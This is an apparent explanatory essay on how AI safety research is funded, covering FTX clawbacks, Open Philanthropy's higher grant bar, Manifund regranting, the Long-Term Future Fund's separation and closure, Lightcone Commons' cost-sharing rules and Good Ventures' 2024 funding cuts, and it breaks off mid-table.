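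- The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, had received $1.25 million. It set the money aside soon after the collapse and later returned it, less legal and administrative costs. ARC's *Funding from FTX* called the decision straightforward because most of the grant was unspent and other supporters were happy to fill the gap.
- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and an office for AI safety researchers, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it. By its own account, it offered the estate a large fraction of its remaining assets, and the estate refused without making a counter-offer.
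- Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX sources in 2022. In a discussion under a post by habryka, in *Habryka’s Quick takes*, it said it had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute more.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, had received $6.5 million. In October 2023 the estate asked a court to help it find out more about those payments, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported.

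FTX's biggest AI payment was an investment rather than a grant. The AI company Anthropic received $500 million, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Anthropic kept the money because FTX's estate owned the resulting shares and could sell them.

The uncertainty was itself hard on people with small grants. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a researcher funded by a regrantor describes waiting for the estate to ask for the money back. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. After that, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees were probably safe unless the estate had already filed a claim against them or they had agreed to extend the deadline.

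### Emergency money

Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost promised money or wanted to return what they had received. It judged these applications by the same standard as others, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It declined to guarantee grantees against clawbacks. A guarantee might have cost little if few claims succeeded, but it could have encouraged the estate to sue, because grantees with a rich backer would be more attractive targets.

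Open Philanthropy also let other large donors add money to this effort or take over particular applications. It says it eventually gave individual grantees $753,162 to help them change careers, and it recorded its grants to affected organisations separately.

Jaan Tallinn doubled the budgets for SFF's quick speculation grants. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* understood this as bringing forward money from the next round rather than adding new money. Getting money earlier still helped grantees with rent and salaries due in December. The nonprofit Nonlinear also offered emergency funding.

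### When the surviving donor raises its bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. On 10 November, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments and announced that it would have to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would make a grant. It gave three reasons: FTX's grantees would now apply to it for funding, its assets had shrunk, and the number of people doing this work was growing.

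Open Philanthropy's staff then ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, together with some made by FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, published in January 2023, reported that about 40% of its own past grantmaking, by dollars, would clearly pass the new bar. Another 30% would pass only under certain conditions, for example if the grant took little time to investigate. Its best single estimate of the share that would pass was 55%.

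Suppose two donors in a field each give $100 million a year to different projects of similar quality, and one of them stops giving.

| What the surviving donor does | Its own grantees | The other donor's grantees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Keeps its bar and ignores the other's grantees | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Considers everyone, but only 55% pass | 55 | 55 | 110 |
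| Raises its bar to 55% and ignores the other's grantees | 55 | 0 | 55 |

*Amounts in $ million.*

Open Philanthropy's approach was closest to the third case, in which the surviving donor spends 10% more than before but total funding falls by 45%. That donor's own grantees bear half of the loss, though they may never have taken any FTX money.

The table covers only existing projects. Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or rise because strong new applicants would replace those that no longer qualified. This would keep money in the field but do little to help organisations in the bottom 45%.

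The fall in assets would have raised the bar for grants even if no other donor had failed, because it reduced the annual budget. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a donor can spend about 8% of its initial capital every year for 20 years before the money runs out. That is $800 million a year from $10 billion, but $400 million a year from $5 billion.

The collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to give more. It assumes by default that the value of grants in a field grows with the logarithm of total spending, so halving the total doubles the value of the next dollar. Partly for this reason, Berger later planned to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over several years, but only if enough grants passed the higher bar.

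### A second donor is only as useful as its money is secure

Suppose an institute gets $1 million a year from each of two donors. If one stops giving, the institute has to find $1 million. If that donor also goes bankrupt and the estate claims back last year's gift, the institute has to find $2 million, equal to its whole annual budget. An institute that had stayed half the size and relied only on the other donor would be in less immediate danger.

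Bankman-Fried's giving depended on the continued success of businesses he controlled. Money that a donor moved into a foundation years earlier is much safer, because creditors generally can't reach it. Open Philanthropy pointed out in its November statement that public estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth excluded assets already in foundations. Those assets could still lose value, as they had that year, but grantees didn't have to worry about returning past grants.

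FTX's commitments also lowered the standard for grants at Open Philanthropy, whose own funding was secure. When money seemed plentiful, Open Philanthropy helped buy Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue. Berger wrote that the grant would not have met the later, higher standard, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the house. Berger didn't consider failing that standard a mistake in itself, since a donor who expects twice as much money should fund some things that look like poor choices if half of it vanishes.

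The promise of FTX money may also have weakened the search for other donors. Moskovitz said he became "quite fixated" on having a plurality of funders again after FTX collapsed, which suggests he had worried about it less while FTX was around.

### Did the regranting work?

FTX Future Fund's early assessment of its regrantors was good, and the collapse had nothing to do with how they chose projects. In June 2022 the fund called regranting the model it was most excited about. Most of the regrants were for opportunities its staff would not otherwise have known about. Staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollars, even without deferring to the regrantor. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

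The fund's speed made a difference in at least one case. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student who had another job offer with a deadline. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach went into biosecurity policy.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The fund assessed its own programme about four months after it began, using examples it had picked, when many recipients had barely started work. It planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but the team resigned within weeks. The fund's 80% figure also doesn't show whether regrantors were finding better projects or just more of the kind the staff already liked. Open Philanthropy included some FTX grants in its ranking but published no separate score for them.

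The programme's strength also made the collapse harder on its grantees. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were for less than $50,000, and many went to individuals without financial reserves or a lawyer.

A few projects outlasted the fund. Ought's Elicit became an independent company in 2023. Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that had received a $1 million investment through a regrantor, later created Manifund, which started its own regranting programme that year.

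## From 2023: regrantors, small funds and shared platforms

After FTX collapsed, AI safety again had only two large donors, and small projects had few places to apply for fast funding. From 2023 onwards, several groups tried to change this. Manifund gave grant budgets to individual researchers, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) became more independent of Open Philanthropy, and new funds opened. In July 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share the cost of grants.

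These groups spread grant decisions among more people. It is much less clear that they brought in more donors, because a good deal of their money came from Tallinn and Good Ventures.

### How regranting works at Manifund

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023, based on an idea from the FTX Future Fund. The programme began with one anonymous donor, whom Manifund's two staff, Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg, met in May 2023 and call "D". D wanted to give about $1.5 million through regrantors D would choose. According to Manifund's review of 2023, D picked five people, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund then chose 11 more, with about $50,000 each, funded mainly by a general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes mostly Tallinn's money.

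Donors can still nominate regrantors or add to one person's budget, but otherwise Manifund chooses. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund says it looks for people who have spotted good projects early, can spare about five hours a month, and know places or subjects that other funders cover badly. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers, who can often get a good project funded without its help. The first ten regrantors for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

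A regrantor finds a project, decides alone whether and how much to give, and posts the reasons on Manifund's website. Manifund then reviews the recommendation, handles the legal agreement and sends the money. It can do all this in less than a week if necessary, while a full SFF round takes months. Most regrants are meant to be between $5,000 and $50,000. Large donors pay an extra 5% towards Manifund's costs.

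Because regrantors decide alone, they can act on knowledge a committee wouldn't have. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to a team led by Jesse Hoogland, whom Hubinger had mentored. But people also tend to know projects close to their own employer. Tristan Hume, another regrantor from Anthropic, directed $150,000 to the training programme MATS. Many MATS graduates join safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, which Manifund itself pointed out as a sign of how much the two regrantors valued the programme. A donor might still prefer someone outside Anthropic to judge that grant.

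The size of regrantors' budgets also matters. Most of D's regrantors were too busy to look for projects, and much of their money was still unspent a few weeks before the end of 2023. Then so many recommendations arrived that Manifund ran out of money and rejected two it would otherwise have approved. In 2024 it tried much smaller budgets, giving 24 people $500 each to invest in charitable projects. They wrote thoughtful comments, but most of the projects needed more than $500, so one person could rarely fund a project alone.

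### Manifund's totals and results

| Year | All money moved, $ million | Regranting, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.06 | about 1.9 |
| 2024 | no comparable figure | 1.6 planned |
| 2025 | about 6, in 234 grants | 2.0, in 146 grants |
| 2026, first half | about 3 | counted in the 2025 cycle |

*The 2025 regranting cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026.*

The two columns differ because Manifund also pays out grants that other people have chosen. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, uses it for a yearly grants programme, which gave $1.35 million to 33 projects in 2024.

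In the 2025 grants listed in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, twelve people each gave about $80,000 or more. Nanda and Becker together gave about 40% of the total, so the money was about as concentrated as if eight regrantors had given equal amounts. Roughly three quarters of the grants were for $10,000 or less, but the largest recipient, the research organisation Forethought, got $365,000, or 18% of the money, from five regrantors. That is surprising for a programme meant to find small projects that others miss.

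Manifund's favourite example of success is Hoogland's team, which became the nonprofit Timaeus. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and that a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving followed, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Manifund calculates that if the early grants had bought shares, they would have been worth $7.6 million, 53 times the original amount and more than the $5.2 million spent on all its regranting so far.

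The calculation is good evidence that the regrantors funded projects early. But it measures fundraising, which may not reflect the quality of the research. It is also an odd measure for a programme that tries to fund what the largest donor overlooks, because a project that Coefficient Giving never funds would score close to zero, however useful it was.

Richardson (2025), a Manifund employee, concedes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Timaeus would probably have found money without the regrants, but says they let it start several months earlier and gave it more financial security. Hoogland agreed that Timaeus had started months earlier as a result, and was fairly sure that the regrantors' public support had helped it win later grants, including $500,000 from SFF.

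Some of the smaller grants are better evidence. Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, so that Long could do five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk was running on about $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it a little more than that. Becker thought philanthropists had avoided it partly because they lacked expertise on China and partly for political reasons. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and funders including Coefficient Giving.

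Manifund chose these examples from 201 projects, so they don't show how a typical regrant turned out. Joel Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* gives a slightly broader picture of one person's record. Becker was the first donor to nearly every project he backed, and most later received significant money from others. This is consistent with him finding good projects early, but other funders might have found them a few months later without him.

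### The Long-Term Future Fund separates from Open Philanthropy

EA Funds, which pools donations from the public, started LTFF in 2017, before Manifund existed. LTFF specialised in small grants to individuals and new organisations, and most of its managers had other jobs in the field. By 2026 it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each.

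By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was closely tied to Open Philanthropy. EA Funds (2023) explained that LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal there, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised its head. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and provided a substantial part of LTFF's budget, although most of LTFF's money came from other donors. Some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who was evaluating EA Funds thought necessary, which suggests that a large funder can influence decisions without trying to.

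Open Philanthropy staff proposed the separation. Bergal would step down as chair that October, and a board member from outside Open Philanthropy would take over Zabel's meetings with EA Funds. Open Philanthropy would replace the fixed grant with a six-month match, adding $2 to every $1 that others gave LTFF, up to $3.5 million. A sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, got the same terms. The match excluded donors who gave the two funds combined more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to related causes. Zabel thought matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on existing large donors.

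EA Funds expected its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to be short of money that winter. The fund had enough good applicants to spend another $1 million a month, but the public was giving only about $120,000. A two-for-one match would raise that to $360,000, leaving a monthly gap of $640,000. Closing it would have taken about $213,000 more a month from the public, since the match tripled the value of each donation.

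EA Funds reported on 21 December 2023 that LTFF had used up the whole match. Eligible donors had given the $1.75 million needed in less than five months, whereas EA Funds had expected $720,000 in six.

While the match ran, however, Open Philanthropy supplied two thirds of the matched money, compared with about 40% of LTFF's funding in 2022. The match was meant to make LTFF less dependent on its largest donor later, but it made LTFF more dependent in the meantime, although smaller donors now decided how much of Open Philanthropy's money LTFF received. Zabel said the matching funds would otherwise probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, so each dollar from the public moved two dollars from Open Philanthropy's grantmakers to LTFF's.

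### LTFF closes and a new fund opens

In 2026 LTFF's managers decided to close it. The fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF* that other funders were now making many small AI safety grants and that the managers had more useful things to do.

Parikh also found that LTFF's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, limited what the fund could support, even though LTFF had gained some independence from its largest donor. The grants he was most excited about were often unusual, going to individuals or companies or to work close to policy. These created legal and reputational risks for the Centre, and he ended up considering only grants it could comfortably handle. He thought this was a reasonable policy for the Centre but didn't want to keep working under it.

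EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with a new full-time team under Lowe Lundin. The fund focuses on technical safety and governance, and EA Funds expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. Anyone can apply, on the theory that funders who start with their own idea of what should exist will miss projects nobody thought to ask for. LTFF gave the new fund about $1 million to start with, and LTFF's managers planned to spend most of their remaining balance through Lightcone Commons.

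The managers wanted a new name because they thought LTFF's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its favourable view of LTFF can't carry over to a fund with a different team and scope. The Transformative AI Fund will therefore have to win over many of LTFF's donors again.

### Lightspeed Grants, the ARM Fund and AISTOF

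Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, had worked on both LTFF and SFF and thought applicants deserved better treatment than either gave them. In 2023 Lightcone launched Lightspeed Grants, which used SFF's method but accepted individuals and projects without a charitable sponsor. Lightcone's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes about five evaluators, whom Lightcone chose with its funders, mainly Tallinn.

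The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) overlaps with LTFF in a similar way. Parikh is its managing director, and some of LTFF's other managers planned to go on making grants there part-time. The ARM Fund works almost entirely on AI.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is more clearly a new decision-maker. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps and has since raised about $30 million from several donors. Zhang makes loans and investments as well as grants. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch. Manifund's general policy is to return repayments and profits to the donor's account, where they can fund other projects. AISTOF also contributes to the British government's Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund whose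 other backers, according to UK AISI, include OpenAI and Microsoft.

### How Lightcone Commons works

Habryka built Lightcone Commons partly out of frustration with SFF. In an interview with Chen, he complained that SFF's application was confusing and that SFF wanted every evaluator to read every application. SFF's decision in 2026 to block quick speculation grants to advocacy organisations pushed him to act. About 25 organisations had been counting on the money, and he guessed that the decision held up between $3 million and $10 million.

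Evaluators were struggling with their workload too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes an SFF round in which more than 200 applications remained after an initial filter. SFF asked evaluators for about 30 hours' work, but Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, sometimes spent several times that. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know.

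The platform keeps the core of SFF's S-process and opens it to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Each evaluator submits a funding order, a list showing which project should get each additional dollar. Donors can write their own funding order, or they can list evaluators in it to direct the money. For example, a donor might give Alice the first $500,000 to direct and split the next $500,000 between Alice and Bob.

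When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose Carla is giving away $3 million and David $1 million. Carla would give a research lab up to $200,000, and David would give it up to $300,000.

| Part of the lab's grant | Carla pays | David pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $200,000, which both want to fund | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Next $100,000, which only David wants to fund | $0 | $100,000 |
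| Total | $150,000 | $150,000 |

If David had waited for Carla to pay her $200,000, he could have added $100,000 and saved $50,000. He could still try this by leaving the lab out of his funding order and giving to it privately. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious.

Under this rule, if David raised his budget to $3 million, he and Carla would split the first $200,000 equally. Carla would save $50,000 and give it to the next project on her list. As with gap-filling, some of David's extra giving would in effect pay for Carla's lower priorities.

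Donors can see the likely result before they commit, and they can withdraw until the end of the round. Once all donors have approved their final grants, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bans anyone who doesn't. Donors can't veto each other's grants. Habryka estimates that a donor needs two or three hours if they bring their own evaluator, about 10 hours to choose among the platform's evaluators, and about 50 to pick projects directly. Giving this way is much easier for a busy person with new wealth than setting up a foundation.

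Donors pay a 5% fee on top of each grant, with discounts for large donors. The platform takes 3% and the evaluator who recommended the grant gets 2%, so an evaluator who directs $2 million earns about $40,000. This pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to tell donors what they want to hear.

Rounds are meant to take place every three months. For projects that can't wait, a donor can give a budget to a direct grantor, who may make grants immediately and alone. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round rejects the project, the grantor normally has $10,000 less to give, though donors can refund part of the grant if the project was nearly funded.

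### The first round's donors

| Donor or fund | Planned for the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others give $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| LTFF | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

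The tentative list adds up to about $24.3 million. If each row counts as one funder, the effective number of funders is about 4, roughly twice the number for SFF's 2026 Main Round.

The round still depended heavily on Tallinn and Moskovitz. Without Moskovitz, the other donors' minimum amounts came to $9.3 million, just short of the $10 million that Tallinn required. LTFF's $2 million would probably have gone to similar projects anyway. The anonymous donors' $5 million, about a fifth of the total, is the most likely to be new money, though either donor may already have been giving to AI safety elsewhere.

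Lightcone Commons planned to announce its recommendations by about 23 October 2026. It does not appear to have published the results by early December.

### More money or more deciders?

Most of these bodies added deciders more clearly than they added original donors.

| Body | Original donors | Adds money? | Adds deciders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's regranting | "D" and Tallinn (through SFF) in 2023; later donors mostly unnamed | Some | Yes, about eight in effect in 2025 |
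| LTFF | The public and Good Ventures | Yes, in small amounts | Yes, more clearly after 2023 |
| Transformative AI Fund | So far, LTFF's past donors | Not yet | Yes, a new team |
| Lightspeed Grants | Mainly Tallinn | Little, if any | Some, about five evaluators |
| ARM Fund | Unnamed | Probably some | Few, as it shares managers with LTFF |
| AISTOF | Several, unnamed | Probably, up to $30 million over three years | Yes, mainly Zhang |
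| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and several others | Perhaps $5 million in its first round | Some, with much overlap |

The people who decide grants at these funds overlap considerably. Parikh led LTFF, directs the ARM Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Habryka has worked on LTFF, SFF, Lightspeed and Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares have evaluated applications for SFF and are now doing so for Lightcone Commons. An applicant who fails to convince these people at one fund may well face them again at the next. Manifund has a milder version of the problem, because several of its 2025 regrantors were first its grantees.

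Attracting new donors has been difficult. Manifund hoped that good grants would persuade the public to add to its regrantors' budgets, but few people did, and Becker saw only one person do so. About 40 people gave a total of $95,000 directly to projects on Manifund's site in 2023, less than 5% of the money that went to grants.

Manifund's newer self-funded option is more promising. Someone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can choose the grants while Manifund handles the paperwork. Manifund hopes to recruit AI company staff who can now sell their shares. Each would be a new donor who also decides where the money goes, though people whose wealth comes from the same few companies are only partly independent of each other.

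None of this has changed the field very much in dollar terms. The roughly $6 million that Manifund moved in 2025 is less than 4% of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. The change is much larger for someone who needs $10,000 to finish a paper and can apply to a dozen regrantors who are able to approve a grant within a week.

### Did Open Philanthropy discourage other funders?

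Habryka thinks the field could have diversified much earlier. The 2024 Open Philanthropy announcement that drew Moskovitz's comments on FTX also warned about relying so heavily on one funder. In the comments, Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund his attempts to fix this problem. He said its staff had discouraged him several times from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and he held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become.

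Neel Nanda objected that Tallinn already wanted to give large sums, so he naturally funded SFF and Lightspeed. If Open Philanthropy had funded them, the result would have looked like regranting. More people might have chosen grants, but the money would still have come from Good Ventures, which could still have stopped it. Nanda allowed one exception, a long-term endowment that Open Philanthropy couldn't take back. That would be expensive, since a fund that gives away $2 million a year at a 5% yearly payout needs $40 million.

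Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, not money for grants. He wanted to build something that would let other donors join Tallinn. He admitted it wasn't crazy for Open Philanthropy to leave Tallinn to pay, and said the refusal had mattered less than the discouragement he had picked up, mostly from casual conversations with staff. He also said he had stopped working on Lightspeed in large part because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong.

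This answers Nanda's objection in principle, because software that attracts new donors diversifies funding regardless of who pays to develop it. But Tallinn was Lightspeed's main funder, and nobody can know whether more support would have attracted others.

Moskovitz wrote that he and Habryka both wanted more diverse funding, and that Good Ventures' position as sole funder was getting in the way. He was sorry that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for lost time and energy. He didn't confirm that the conversations had happened as Habryka described them.

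The rest of the record is mixed. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) offered to help Open Philanthropy "decentralize funding to other decisionmakers", and Open Philanthropy turned it down. But Lightspeed, Habryka's own programme, also rejected a request to fund Manifund's regranting, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of hostility to other funders. Open Philanthropy had also proposed LTFF's separation itself and spent up to $3.5 million on making it work. It may have welcomed independent funders in general but doubted the ones Habryka wanted to build. Moskovitz has since backed one of them, Lightcone Commons. He planned to give $5 million for its first round and was prepared to give another $10 million over the first year if that round went well.

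## 2024: Good Ventures narrows what it will fund

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, stopped funding several kinds of work, including some in AI safety, and stopped taking on new causes. The cuts were small compared with its total giving, but several of the groups that lost funding had no other funder of similar size.

### What Good Ventures announced

Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in its remaining areas. By default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term. Berger (2024) relayed the decision in *An update from Good Ventures*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June.

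The percentages cover all of Good Ventures' causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that Good Ventures gave away about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, which would put the cuts below $30 million. Some of those cuts were to work on wild animals and on farmed shrimp and insects, so the cuts to AI safety were smaller than that.

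Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that it was not judging the value of the grantees' work. It thought it was "very likely" passing up significant opportunities.

### Which AI work lost access

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, although several commenters on Berger's post asked for one. Outsiders' information comes from different people, and some of it is much more certain than the rest.

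| Area | Who said so | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds: whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration | Berger, in the post itself | Official |
| Parts of the rationality community | Dustin Moskovitz, in comments, and Habryka | Confirmed by the donor, but with unclear limits |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy groups | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, in late 2024 | Confirmed, but with unclear limits |
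| Research on humanity's long-run future | Berger, in October 2025 | Implied when Good Ventures relaxed its position |
| Outreach to high school students | Benjamin Todd, in December 2024 | An outsider's list |

Berger described digital minds as a possible new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund, so it was not strictly an exit. A staff member at the research organisation Rethink Priorities speculatively estimated that the organisation had lost significant funding for this work, so some money had probably been reaching the subject already.

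The rationality community is a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worried about AI long before most people did. It formed around LessWrong, the forum that Lightcone runs. Moskovitz wrote that he didn't want "to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm.

The sharpest disagreement was over policy groups. Habryka had inferred that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center". Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, said the limits were fuzzy but much less strict. Good Ventures had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such groups to other donors. He thought good proposals were scarcer than money, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were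 available.

Habryka's version looks exaggerated next to Muehlhauser's answer. But Muehlhauser's original post, written to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded, did not mention Good Ventures' reluctance. He confirmed it only after a reader asked. Someone thinking of starting a conservative AI policy group needed to know that the largest donor might not fund them.

### Costs other than money

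Good Ventures' official explanation was that it had grown too quickly. Each new cause took up its leaders' time and energy, which they had not properly planned for. They wanted to focus on fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly.

Moskovitz went further in the comments. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources "more finite than capital", and gave several examples of how grants used them up:

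- In 2019 Good Ventures had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not even voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him. A public statement helped only a little.
- Research on digital minds, he feared, would encourage people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humans, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.
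- His political giving made him anxious about retribution. He believed in that work enough to accept the cost, but he was less willing to do so for causes he felt unsure about.
- He no longer wanted to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

He had first tried to deal with such problems grant by grant. He wrote that this failed because he couldn't tell well enough from his initial impression of a grantee how things would turn out, and he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. So he cut whole categories, choosing those that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential".

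One commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent endowment, which could fund unusual work without involving Moskovitz. He replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for the endowment's grants, as they had over Boudin.

If Moskovitz was right, adding regrantors would not have solved his problem. A regrantor can choose the projects, but the public may still blame the person who supplied the money. Another donor giving their own money would share both the blame and the cost, and Moskovitz said this was why he wanted other donors.

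Berger drew a similar lesson for the whole field. He wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was "a structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. More funders would make grantees' income steadier. They would also reduce the time and energy Good Ventures had to spend as by far the largest funder, which might make it less likely to pull out of more areas.

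This argument is weak on timing, because Good Ventures could leave an area in a day, while a new donor might take years to arrive. Keeping the list of dropped areas private made this worse. The June decision had just left projects that small donors could support without merely replacing money Good Ventures would have given. Moskovitz declined to give details because he expected each one to start another argument on the forum. That was understandable, given how the discussion was going, but it hid the funding gaps from the people he hoped would fill them.

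### Did grants have to be obviously safe?

Habryka gave the fullest version of the critics' case in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), an episode of a podcast that Timothy Telleen-Lawton co-hosts. By his account, Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a good project with little reputational risk no longer qualified unless the risk was obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

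Suppose staff find 20 good projects that might look bad to an outsider, and conclude after some checking that 15 are harmless. If the donor only has time to hear about three of those, the other 12 go unfunded, even though nobody has decided they are dangerous.

Berger wrote in his post that Open Philanthropy would now apply a higher bar to grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", so its staff would face more constraints. This is close to the mechanism Habryka described, but Berger did not say that reputation was the only thing that used up bandwidth. He also noted that staff had never had complete freedom, because their grants had always gone through a review.

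Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. Muehlhauser had already answered some of the wider criticism in late 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most of the opportunities it saw, and that most guesses about its reasons were wrong. It also advised other philanthropists, and in the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to work on catastrophic risks. Some of this money went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

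Habryka thought this helped little, because the other donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. He estimated that Good Ventures provided more than 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said that was untrue, particularly for his own team. Open Philanthropy later put the 2024 figure at about 85% across all causes, so Habryka's estimate seems too high, though he was also trying to exclude gifts the other donors would have made without advice. Even at 85%, an applicant whom Good Ventures ruled out lost access to most of the money.

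People also disagreed about Moskovitz's motives. In the original discussion, he had endorsed a comment that said he and Cari Tuna had strong opinions about anything that might harm their reputation or was "weird" enough to cause other problems. He later withdrew the endorsement because readers had noticed only the part about reputation. The argument resumed in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, where one commenter thought Habryka's summary left out Moskovitz's sense of moral responsibility for the effects of his funding. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture.

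Moskovitz's examples fit both descriptions. In the Boudin affair, he was blamed for something he hadn't chosen, while his objection to paying for a platform would apply even if nobody found out. His motive makes little difference to an applicant's grant this year, but it affects the chance of changing his mind. A donor worried about publicity might agree to give quietly or alongside others, but one who feels responsible for the result probably won't.

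Habryka also objected to how Good Ventures had described the cuts. Lightcone could no longer get Good Ventures money, even though it worked on AI safety, which remained one of the funder's priorities. To him, the cuts looked more like a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions than a shorter list of causes. Moskovitz answered that he had needed "broad strokes" to drop the areas that were causing trouble, since he could not know every grantee.

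They also disagreed about how the cuts would affect the field's ability to attract other donors. Habryka believed that the field's stranger ideas had attracted Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and that dropping those ideas would put off people like them. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and thought a less fringe movement might have built a much larger coalition. Both could be right about different donors, since someone who made a fortune in cryptocurrency may enjoy ideas that would make a traditional foundation's board nervous.

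### How a 5% cut becomes an 80% cut

Suppose a large donor gives $100 million a year to a field and all other donors together give $25 million, with 5% of each amount going to one niche. The large donor then moves its niche funding to the rest of the field.

| | Before, $ million | After, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Large donor's grants to the niche | 5.00 | 0 |
| Other donors' grants to the niche | 1.25 | 1.25 |
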